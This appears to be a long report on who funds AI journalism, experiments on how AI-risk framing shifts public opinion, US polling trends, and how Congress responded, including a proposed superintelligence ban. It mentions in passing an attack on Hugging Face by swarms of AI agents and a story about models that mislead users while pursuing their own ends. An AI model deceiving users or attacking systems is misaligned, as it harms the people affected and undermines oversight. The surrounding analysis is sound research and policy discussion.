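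Coefficient Giving told Semafor that it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company, who would not discuss them on the record, said the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. Tani thought that fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate to accept reporters whose salaries come from a group with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow itself but ended the agreement before publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

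The Washington Examiner published its article at about the same time. Its reporter reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. The article gave no counts and did not compare the fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters, who also wrote a great deal about safety and regulation that year. Its examples include deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders, biased models and the energy that data centres use. Only one example, about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is close to the loss of control over AI that worries Tarbell's main donors.

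The Examiner returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). The article made a different accusation, that the warnings come from people close to one of OpenAI's competitors.

A similar dispute involved The New York Times, which hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI for its opinion section. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market debut, the Times published Sun's essay about what Anthropic's employees believe. Earlier in the year, Sun had received $50,000 from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose stake in Anthropic was soon worth more than $55 million. The essay did not disclose this. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a story by the American website ZeroHedge.

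The Omidyar Network replied that its resident journalists have full editorial independence. Tarbell had also given Sun a grant, but Crosson said it was for an August article on data centres, which disclosed the funding. There is no direct evidence that an investor influenced the essay. Still, the Times could have mentioned the connection in a sentence, and readers deciding how far to trust an essay about Anthropic would have wanted to know about it.

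The same summary noted that the editor of Transformer, a newsletter Tarbell publishes, had called on Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Tarbell's promise not to direct coverage applies to fellows in other newsrooms, but readers may find it hard to separate those reporters from a newsletter that campaigns under Tarbell's name.

### Donor-funded advisers in Congress

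In 2023, two years before the NBC dispute, Politico examined who was paying for the advice that lawmakers receive. According to Tani, it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was funding fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices, and that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. The Washington Examiner later reported that Horizon had also placed fellows in think tanks and other government offices, where some worked on policies that matter to effective altruists.

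A fellow in a senator's office may influence a hearing more than a fellow in a newsroom does, because staff help find witnesses and draft many of the questions. On the other hand, Congress has few people who understand AI well, and a senator can ignore a fellow's advice or hear other views from their own staff.

Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner included a reply from Horizon, so readers who know the story only from their summaries have heard one side. Tani reported that Politico's articles had bothered Open Philanthropy, which hired more experienced political communications staff. The foundation told Semafor that AI could speed up science and economic growth but might also bring unprecedented risks, and called this "a common-sense view" that leaders across the political spectrum share. That defends its opinions, but a foundation with sensible opinions can still have too much influence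 over the people who write laws.

### A rival programme on present harms

The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, funds reporters who investigate what AI is doing now. In September 2026 it announced nine fellows from five continents, who can each receive up to $25,000 over ten months. They will report on data centres and other infrastructure, surveillance, and the models that governments use to make decisions. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

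This treats warnings of extinction and OpenAI's gifts as parts of one campaign, although in the NBC dispute OpenAI was fighting people who give such warnings. It is also more openly political than anything in Tarbell's promises of independence. Each Pulitzer fellow must now write a plan for bringing the findings to people who can use them, including policymakers. That requirement should also concern an editor who worries that Tarbell's donors want new laws.

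The programme is much smaller than Tarbell's. Its nine fellows can receive at most $225,000 in total, less than Tarbell's grant to one team at NPR. Its funders include the MacArthur and Ford foundations and the Omidyar Network. At least one of these funders owns shares in Anthropic, yet the programme supports journalism critical of talk of extinction. This makes it harder to guess a story's slant from a list of donors.

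Tofel worries less about gifts from wealthy individuals than about gifts from companies, because he expects there to be many such donors with different motives. That may turn out to be true of AI journalism as a whole, but Tarbell still gets almost 90% of its money from one foundation.

### How to find out whether the money matters

The simplest test would compare stories by funded and unfunded reporters about the same hearing, so that differences between hearings could not explain differences in the coverage. Researchers could read the stories with the bylines hidden and record which of the witnesses' claims each one kept. They could also check whether Tarbell's fellows are as critical of Anthropic as of OpenAI, which would test the Washington Examiner's suspicion, and whether the fellows make fewer mistakes, as Hobbhahn believes.

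People who apply to Tarbell are probably more interested in AI risk than other reporters, and would write about it more whoever paid them. It would therefore be better to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place and found other work in journalism. Researchers could also compare a newsroom's coverage before and after a fellow arrives in September with coverage over the same months at newsrooms without one. This would show whether the newsroom published more about AI in total, which a comparison of individual stories would miss. A study of a single hearing would be far too small, because only one or two fellows might be there.

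Studying the effect of OpenAI's funding on coverage would require a different sample. Many of the newsrooms OpenAI supports are local and probably don't often send reporters to Senate hearings, so a better study would compare how funded and unfunded outlets cover OpenAI itself.

Nobody appears to have published either comparison. The Washington Examiner came closest, but it did not compare the fellows with unfunded reporters. Anyone who attempts one will need lists of recipients from the funders, because news outlets don't always disclose the funding upfront. NBC's readers learned who had paid the reporter only after OpenAI complained.

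## Does the coverage change what the public believes about AI risk?

Reading a single article about AI's dangers makes people think worse of AI, at least for the next few minutes. It is much harder to tell whether years of reporting on congressional hearings have changed what Americans believe, because people who read about the hearings also use chatbots, lose jobs and hear about accidents, which can also affect their views.

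### What one article does

In May 2024, researchers ran a survey experiment with 3,165 Americans, later published in Science Communication. They assigned people to three groups at random, so any difference between the groups afterwards would come from the reading or from chance. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about better diagnosis, more efficient work, public safety and personalised lessons. A second group read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects but warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write. The control group read nothing more.

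The participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives each group's average difference from the control group.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
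| How important is federal regulation? | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | no clear effect | +0.31 |

A fall of 0.80 is equivalent to four in five readers moving down by one point. The bad news had at least twice the effect of the good news. The bad news changed opinions of AI much more than support for regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted regulation. The second and third rows are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake in the published article.

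The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, which probably explains why it ended up with 1,330 people while the other two groups had 829 and 877. The effects therefore describe people who read to the end more than people who glance at a story, and part of the difference may come from comparing patient readers with everyone else.

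Shorter messages have much less effect. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues showed people single sentences, sometimes with pictures. Among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55 per cent supported developing it, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no message. Someone who sees only a headline about extinction may respond more like Bingaman's participants than like people who read 405 words.

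### Messages about bias

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger set of experiments, with 7,867 American adults. The institute advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. Its researchers tested 32 short messages in three rounds. The messages were about biased data and the harm it does to poor and minority communities, so they belong to the ethics frame. Participants looked at one message for at least 30 seconds, or at none, and then rated their agreement with statements such as "Algorithms can't be biased". The researchers converted the answers to 100-point scales.

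The published effects are small, between about 2 and 7 per cent. A message comparing AI to an echo of powerful people's interests raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 per cent. A version that didn't mention power raised it by less than 2 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Two messages about the people who build and run AI lowered agreement with the claim that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent.

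Some of these results may be due to chance. The researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. If they checked 32 messages against all five sets of questions, they made 160 comparisons, and about eight would pass that test even if no message had any effect. The researchers describe no correction for this. The dates are also confusing. The institute, which published the results in May 2026, says it ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also says it drew on discussion groups from August 2023 when choosing what to test.

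Some participants in the interviews and discussion groups began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. According to the FrameWorks Institute, they seemed reassured when they read that AI finds patterns in data and isn't aware or conscious as people are. The institute recommends this definition partly because it makes such fears less prominent, so that people can think about bias.

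The participants were reassured by a fact that has little bearing on the danger. Stuart Russell warned the Senate in 2023 about machines that pursue the wrong objective, which they could do without being conscious. The attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on the agents having feelings. A reporter who uses the same definition could unintentionally reassure readers in the same way.

### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

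The FrameWorks researchers treat fear of a takeover as an obstacle to discussing present harms. Other critics believe AI companies benefit from the fear. Critics of Sam Altman's first hearing said something similar in 2023, as did a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

The fullest version of the argument is in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. When scientists found that smoking was dangerous, cigarette companies answered that the evidence was weak and more research was needed. Most industries have since copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous dangers that haven't happened yet. According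 to the article, this makes present harms look minor and suggests that only the people who build such powerful systems know how to control them.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination and threatened the companies' profits. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. All this could have happened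 without a secret plan. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably just noticed that the extinction story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

The order of events fits the distraction argument, but it fits other arguments too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each premise of the distraction argument. One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. The paper also accepts that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

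Altman's May 2025 testimony seems to count against Kayser-Bril's argument that warning of catastrophe is the best way to avoid regulation, because Altman's opening remarks contained no such warning. Kayser-Bril could reply that Altman no longer needed the tactic in front of a friendly committee. Yoshua Bengio and Russell also supported the call for a pause, and neither ran an AI company that stood to gain from it.

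### Testing one part of the argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about the harm AI does now. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Each participant saw either five headlines on one subject (existential risk, present harms or benefits) or none.

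The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase may be due to chance, given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

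One result favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was probably chance. Its reported figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so any such distraction from extinction headlines is probably small among American readers.

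Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that Hoes had checked the common claim that discussing long-term AI risks distracts from present ones, and that "the claim simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that such discussion "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present risks.

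Hoes's caution is justified because participants can rate both kinds of danger eight out of ten without having to choose between them. A senator with seven minutes for questions has less time for biased hiring software after asking about rogue AI, and an editor with room for one AI story has to pick one. Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about politicians, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result for individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, institutions' agendas and regulators' attention.

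Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but their article reports only the ratings. Rankings test for distraction more directly than ratings do, because one risk can move up only if another moves down.

Existential risk had a low share in the count by Allaham and colleagues, but that can't show whether a big extinction story takes space from a story on bias in the same week. Comparing coverage of bias in weeks with and without a prominent warning could test this.

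Some campaigners who take extinction seriously worry instead that nobody is listening. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about events unlike anything they have experienced. They also note that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after leading scientists and executives signed a public warning in May 2023.

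This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a message can change someone's beliefs without making them want to act. But it makes it harder to believe that the general public has been too preoccupied with extinction to notice anything else.

### How long the effects last

All these experimenters questioned people soon after they read the messages, and none reports asking the same people again later. Research on other subjects suggests that framing effects often fade within days or weeks. In 2003 James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that the framing of an article on campaign finance changed readers' opinions at first, but that the effect was gone ten days later. In 2011 Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found effects that were still measurable after two weeks.

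Druckman and Nelson also found that the effect survived discussion in groups where everyone had read the same version of the article, but disappeared in groups whose members had read conflicting ones. In 2010 Dennis Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages reached people at different times, most people gave more weight to the latest one. A frightening report on a hearing might therefore have little influence on a reader two weeks later, especially one who has since seen an advertisement about AI curing diseases. Weeks of stories about the same incident, as in September 2026, are more likely to leave a lasting impression.

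An audience can come to see AI as riskier even after hearing both sides. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of a Harvard audience that heard a talk and then a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. There was no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are unusually willing to listen. The speakers also had much longer to explain themselves than a witness gets in a news report.

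### Polls before and after the hearings

If coverage had a large and lasting effect on the country, it should appear when pollsters repeat a question without changing the wording.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked five times, in the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table leaves out Pew's 2021 version of the question because it began with a definition of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) both track whether people think AI does more harm than good, though Quinnipiac asks specifically about daily life. Quinnipiac also asks workers whether AI may make their jobs obsolete. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*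 reports a later answer.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (Dec) | 52% (Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | no figure | 40% | no figure | 31% | 39% (May) |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | no figure | no figure | no figure | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar) |
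| Concerned about own job, workers only (Quinnipiac University) | no figure | 24% (May) | no figure | 21% (Apr) | 30% (Mar) |
| Concerned AI will end the human race (YouGov) | no figure | 46% (Apr), 43% (Nov) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | no figure | no figure |
| **Main hearings** | none | 16 May, 25 July | September | 8 May | 30 September |

The biggest change is in Pew's figures, which rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Altman and Dario Amodei both testified in that period, and Pew began its August survey six days after Amodei's testimony. But the two surveys can't separate the effect of the hearings from that of other events. ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before the December survey, and millions of people tried it over the next eight months. In the same months, researchers and executives published two open letters, one calling for a pause and one warning of extinction.

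YouGov's question about extinction is closer to what some of the witnesses warned about, and the results are even weaker evidence that the hearings changed opinion. Concern was highest in April 2023, before either hearing, and slightly lower in November, after both. By the end of 2024 it had fallen by ten points, while Pew's figure had hardly moved. YouGov's figure rose again during 2025. The comparison is imperfect because two earlier questions in the April poll may have affected the answers. Concern also grew in Britain, where YouGov recorded a ten-point rise in 2023 in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. British newspapers covered Altman's testimony, but probably few people there followed the Senate closely.

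The later hearings had no obvious effect on the polls either. In September 2024 Helen Toner told senators about "literal human extinction", and Pew's next figure was one point lower, well within the margin of error. Gallup's figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, a period that included most of Richard Blumenthal's hearings on AI. It makes little sense to credit the hearings with the earlier rise when nobody would claim that they reassured the public. But steady figures don't prove that a hearing had no effect, because people finding AI useful could have offset a small increase in worry.

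### Why did opinion sour in 2026?

Both Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded more negative opinions of AI in spring 2026, before Josh Hawley's hearing and the attack on Hugging Face. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year. The share expecting more good fell by four points, and the share with no opinion fell by seven.

Worry about jobs is one likely reason opinion has worsened. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent. In Gallup's survey, opinion worsened most among adults under 30, of whom 47 per cent now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent the year before. The share of this group who expect AI to cut jobs rose by 13 points. Young people looking for a first job can form this view from their own experience, without hearing about it from Congress.

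More people were also using AI and could judge it for themselves. Fifty-one per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had used it to research a topic, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about one adult in four uses chatbots every day.

While 70 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, only 30 per cent of workers are concerned about their own jobs, and 48 per cent are not concerned at all. Many people must have formed their view of the wider economy from something other than their own workplace. News reports are an obvious candidate, as are conversations, social media and the AI companies' own predictions. Some workers may also be too optimistic about their own jobs.

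Surveys a year apart can't isolate the effect of a hearing. Pollsters would have to interview people every day for a few weeks before and after it to see whether opinion moved that week, and whether it moved more among people who had seen the coverage. The results could still mislead, because people who follow hearings differ from people who don't. It would be better to pay a random half of a panel to read the coverage and then question everyone on the panel a month later.

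### Belief and importance

The table stops in June 2026. Pollsters have asked about AI since the attack on Hugging Face, but they have worded their questions differently. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in September, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That is twice YouGov's figure for late 2024, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction had doubled, as a careless reporter might write, because YouGov asked about a much stronger claim, that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

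The pollsters also recruited their respondents differently. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov questions people who have signed up to a panel. Roser excluded polls of sign-up panels because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew put the same question to a random sample. The framing experiments also used volunteers, but this matters less because they compare one group of volunteers with another.

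Similar results from two polls on the pace of AI are not good evidence that the events of the summer changed nothing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a figure of 63 per cent from a February survey. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 per cent from a September survey by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. However, the pollsters worded their questions differently, and 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure".

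People can also believe in a danger without making it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to voters who worry about AI but worry more about paying the rent. Still, the size of the gap suggests that more than three years of hearings and headlines had done little to move AI up voters' list of concerns.

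The 27 per cent is also hard to reconcile with expert opinion. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, which few people would call likely. Voters may have good reasons for being more pessimistic in 2026 than researchers were in 2023. They may also have answered imprecisely, or heard the warnings in the news without the probability estimates.

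The September poll also measured how much people care about the issues that witnesses and senators emphasise. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for The Associated Press that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, although senators had by then held hearings about winning the AI race for more than a year.

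## Does the coverage change what lawmakers do?

If news of a hearing changes what Congress does, it probably works mainly through the 500 or so members who weren't there, since the senators who questioned the witness already know what was said. The absent members may hear about the testimony from the news, from colleagues or from voters. Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December 2026, so most of the evidence concerns smaller steps, such as what members post online, which emails legislators respond to and which bills they put forward.

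### Tweets and newspaper articles

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, measured whether members of Congress pay more attention to AI when other people do. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, collected three sets of texts from January 2017 to December 2019:

- 4,895,518 tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI
- 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress
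- 5,773 New York Times articles that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence"

Schiff searched the texts for keywords for the innovation, competition and ethics frames. A text counted towards a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count towards all three. Among the congressional tweets, 417 used the innovation frame, 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame.

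The next step was to compare the weekly totals. Two things that both grow over three years can look connected even if they have nothing to do with each other, so the main model deals with changes from one week to the next. In its simplest form it is:

change in congressional tweets = β × change in Times articles + e + θ × last week's e

Here e is the part of the change that Times coverage doesn't explain, and θ allows some of last week's e to carry over. β is the strength of the link. Schiff reports it as the number of extra tweets that go with a rise of one standard deviation in Times coverage. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical week is from the average.

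Members of Congress normally posted 6.66 tweets about AI a week. When Times coverage was one standard deviation higher, they posted 0.87 more, or 13.1 per cent. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong.

| Frame | Extra tweets a week | Usual number | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI coverage | 0.87 | 6.66 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
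| Innovation | 0.41 | 2.28 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | 0.27 | 1.98 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.736 |

The link amounts to 0.87 extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, an increase of about 9 per cent if the usual number is 9.5 a week. That average comes from dividing 1,477 tweets by about 156 weeks, but the model's average is 6.66. The same calculation gives 37 Times articles a week, twice the 18.56 in the model. Schiff may have removed duplicates before running the model.

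Schiff suggests that lawmakers may listen to the public and the media only when they discuss AI's economic side. The Times figures are too rough to support this. The increase for ethics is about as large as the one for all AI coverage, and its p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05. The increases for innovation and ethics differ by 0.14 tweets a week, or one tweet every seven weeks. Because about 90 per cent of the Times articles contained an innovation keyword, counting those articles is almost the same as counting all of them.

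The share of Congress's AI tweets that used the competition frame grew from almost none to about a quarter in three years, but there is no sign that members were following the Times's coverage. Schiff thinks they may have relied on military and foreign policy experts instead. The study has no separate frame for loss of control, though Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become more popular.

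### Who was following whom?

The link also runs the other way. When members of Congress tweeted one standard deviation more about AI, the Times published 1.57 more articles than its usual 18.56, an increase of 8.5 per cent. The difference between the two percentages doesn't show that the Times influences Congress more than Congress influences the Times. Both calculations compare the same tweets with the same articles in the same weeks, so anything that raised both totals would produce a link in each direction. The percentages differ partly because the Times published more articles than members posted tweets.

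Schiff's second model is better suited to finding out who moved first. It includes the public, Congress and the Times together, and estimates how attention in one week affects attention over the following weeks. The effect of the Times on Congress was borderline, with a range of plausible values that included zero. The public had a clearer effect, accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

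In the weekly model, extra Times coverage had no measurable effect on the public's tweets, so the model doesn't show newspapers influencing Congress through the public. People who put #AI in a tweet are also unusual. They may work in the industry or follow it closely, and their interests may differ from those of most voters. Schiff points out that a 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

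Outside events are a problem for both models. When President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, reporters and members of Congress each had a reason to write about it, whether or not the other did. Schiff accepts that the results can't reliably show cause and effect, but thinks it plausible that few other influences bring AI to lawmakers' attention. That seems doubtful, because companies also talk to lawmakers directly, as Sam Altman did over dinner in 2023.

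Tweeting is also a low-effort form of attention, since an aide can write a tweet in a minute and it commits the member to nothing. The figures date from several years before ChatGPT, when all of Congress posted about seven tweets a week on AI. News coverage might matter more now because there is so much of it, or less because members have many other ways to learn about AI.

Researchers studying disaster relief have separated the effect of news coverage from that of outside events. In 2007 Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the US government was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or other big news. The Olympics reduce news coverage of an earthquake without making it less serious, so the coverage itself must have affected relief. A similar study could compare what lawmakers did after AI hearings held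 on quiet news days with what they did after hearings that a bigger story pushed out of the news. The effect would probably be smaller, because a few officials can approve disaster relief, while a law needs majorities in both chambers.

### An experiment with 7,300 emails

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices for their study *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, each combining one of three approaches with one of two frames.

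- The first approach was a story. In the ethics version it was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The competition version was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China.
- The second was expert information, with a fact sheet.
- The control emails gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website.

All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent, which Schiff and Schiff treat as equally effective. Offices also responded equally to the two frames, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff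 and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

Clicks are weak evidence of persuasion. A legislator may open a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity and still think the police should keep the software, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. The control email was also rather dull, since it offered a think tank's website. An increase of 34 per cent can also sound larger than it is. If 30 offices in 1,000 had responded to the control email, the increase would bring that to about 40 in 1,000.

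The experiment gives reporters some reason to think that a good story can get a lawmaker's attention on a technical subject, though the story may not affect what the lawmaker does next. Richard Blumenthal liked Stuart Russell's email story in July 2023 but then asked about elections.

### When AI becomes a party issue

Coverage might also affect whether Democrats and Republicans can work together. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), looked at why early AI laws in the states often had support from both parties. They identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

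- how people define the problem
- what remedy they propose
- who speaks in favour of it
- which existing area of policy they attach it to

Politicians have some choice about the last of these, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator who wants rules for software that assesses defendants could present them as criminal justice reform, which already divides the parties, or as open government, which may not.

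The study combines a survey with four case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Republicans were slightly overrepresented. Offices that answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in AI than most. All four case studies are of laws that passed, and these likely had broader support than bills that fail.

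Jacobson and colleagues found that cooperation became harder because AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from vague agreement to arguments about strong rules. They did not study news coverage, but reporters pass on many of the signals described in the study. Josh Hawley called AI agents a product, which makes their behaviour a matter for the courts. The September 2026 announcement of Bernie Sanders's bill called AI companies' owners "oligarchs", which makes the bill part of an argument about wealth. A Republican who fears losing control of AI may find Hawley's description easier to support, and a reporter who quotes only the Sanders announcement could make the same fear sound like a left-wing cause.

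The choice of witness may have a similar effect. According to the study, academics helped keep bipartisan support, while technology executives and civil rights groups could turn one party against a proposal. A story that quotes only the chief executive on a panel therefore leaves out the witnesses most likely to appeal to both parties.

In September 2026, members of each party still disagreed among themselves about AI regulation, though Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026).

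### What happened to the 2023 framework

The clearest case of hearings leading to a proposal is the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023, less than four months after Altman's first testimony. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop advanced AI, and to let people hold those companies liable for harm. The framework also covered exports, transparency and the protection of children.

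Several of these ideas, such as an agency and a right to sue, had come up at the hearings. But Blumenthal and Hawley had led the hearings and heard them there in person. Coverage could have helped win over other members, but the framework was only an outline and Congress never turned it into law.

In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and evaluate the danger of incidents such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley told reporters that the government was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

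A year later, the two senators were still asking for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quoted their letter to congressional leaders, in which they argued that recent attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The quoted passages don't mention any of the witnesses who had warned the senators since 2023. An actual break-in was probably more persuasive than testimony to colleagues who had not been at the hearings.

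### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. They released the bill on 23 September. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story, it would also:

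- create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence
- pause the development of the most advanced AI until the department has written safety rules
- require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems
- allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations

The Associated Press story defined superintelligence slightly more narrowly than the bill's official summary. Cappelletti wrote that the bill would ban a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one that could plan and carry out actions to destroy or disempower humanity. The official summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore start at roughly the level that Helen Toner called artificial general intelligence in 2024.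 A reader of the Associated Press story would think that companies could go further before breaking the law. Cappelletti had received the bill in advance, so the difference may come from the bill's own wording.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence five days before the Anthropic employees' warnings and almost four weeks before Hawley's hearing, so neither can have prompted it. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had come out eight days before the announcement. News coverage may have had some influence, because the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the line "Nearly every day, there is a frightening new story". But politicians often say this about causes they already support, and Sanders had organised a panel on the existential threat from AI in April.

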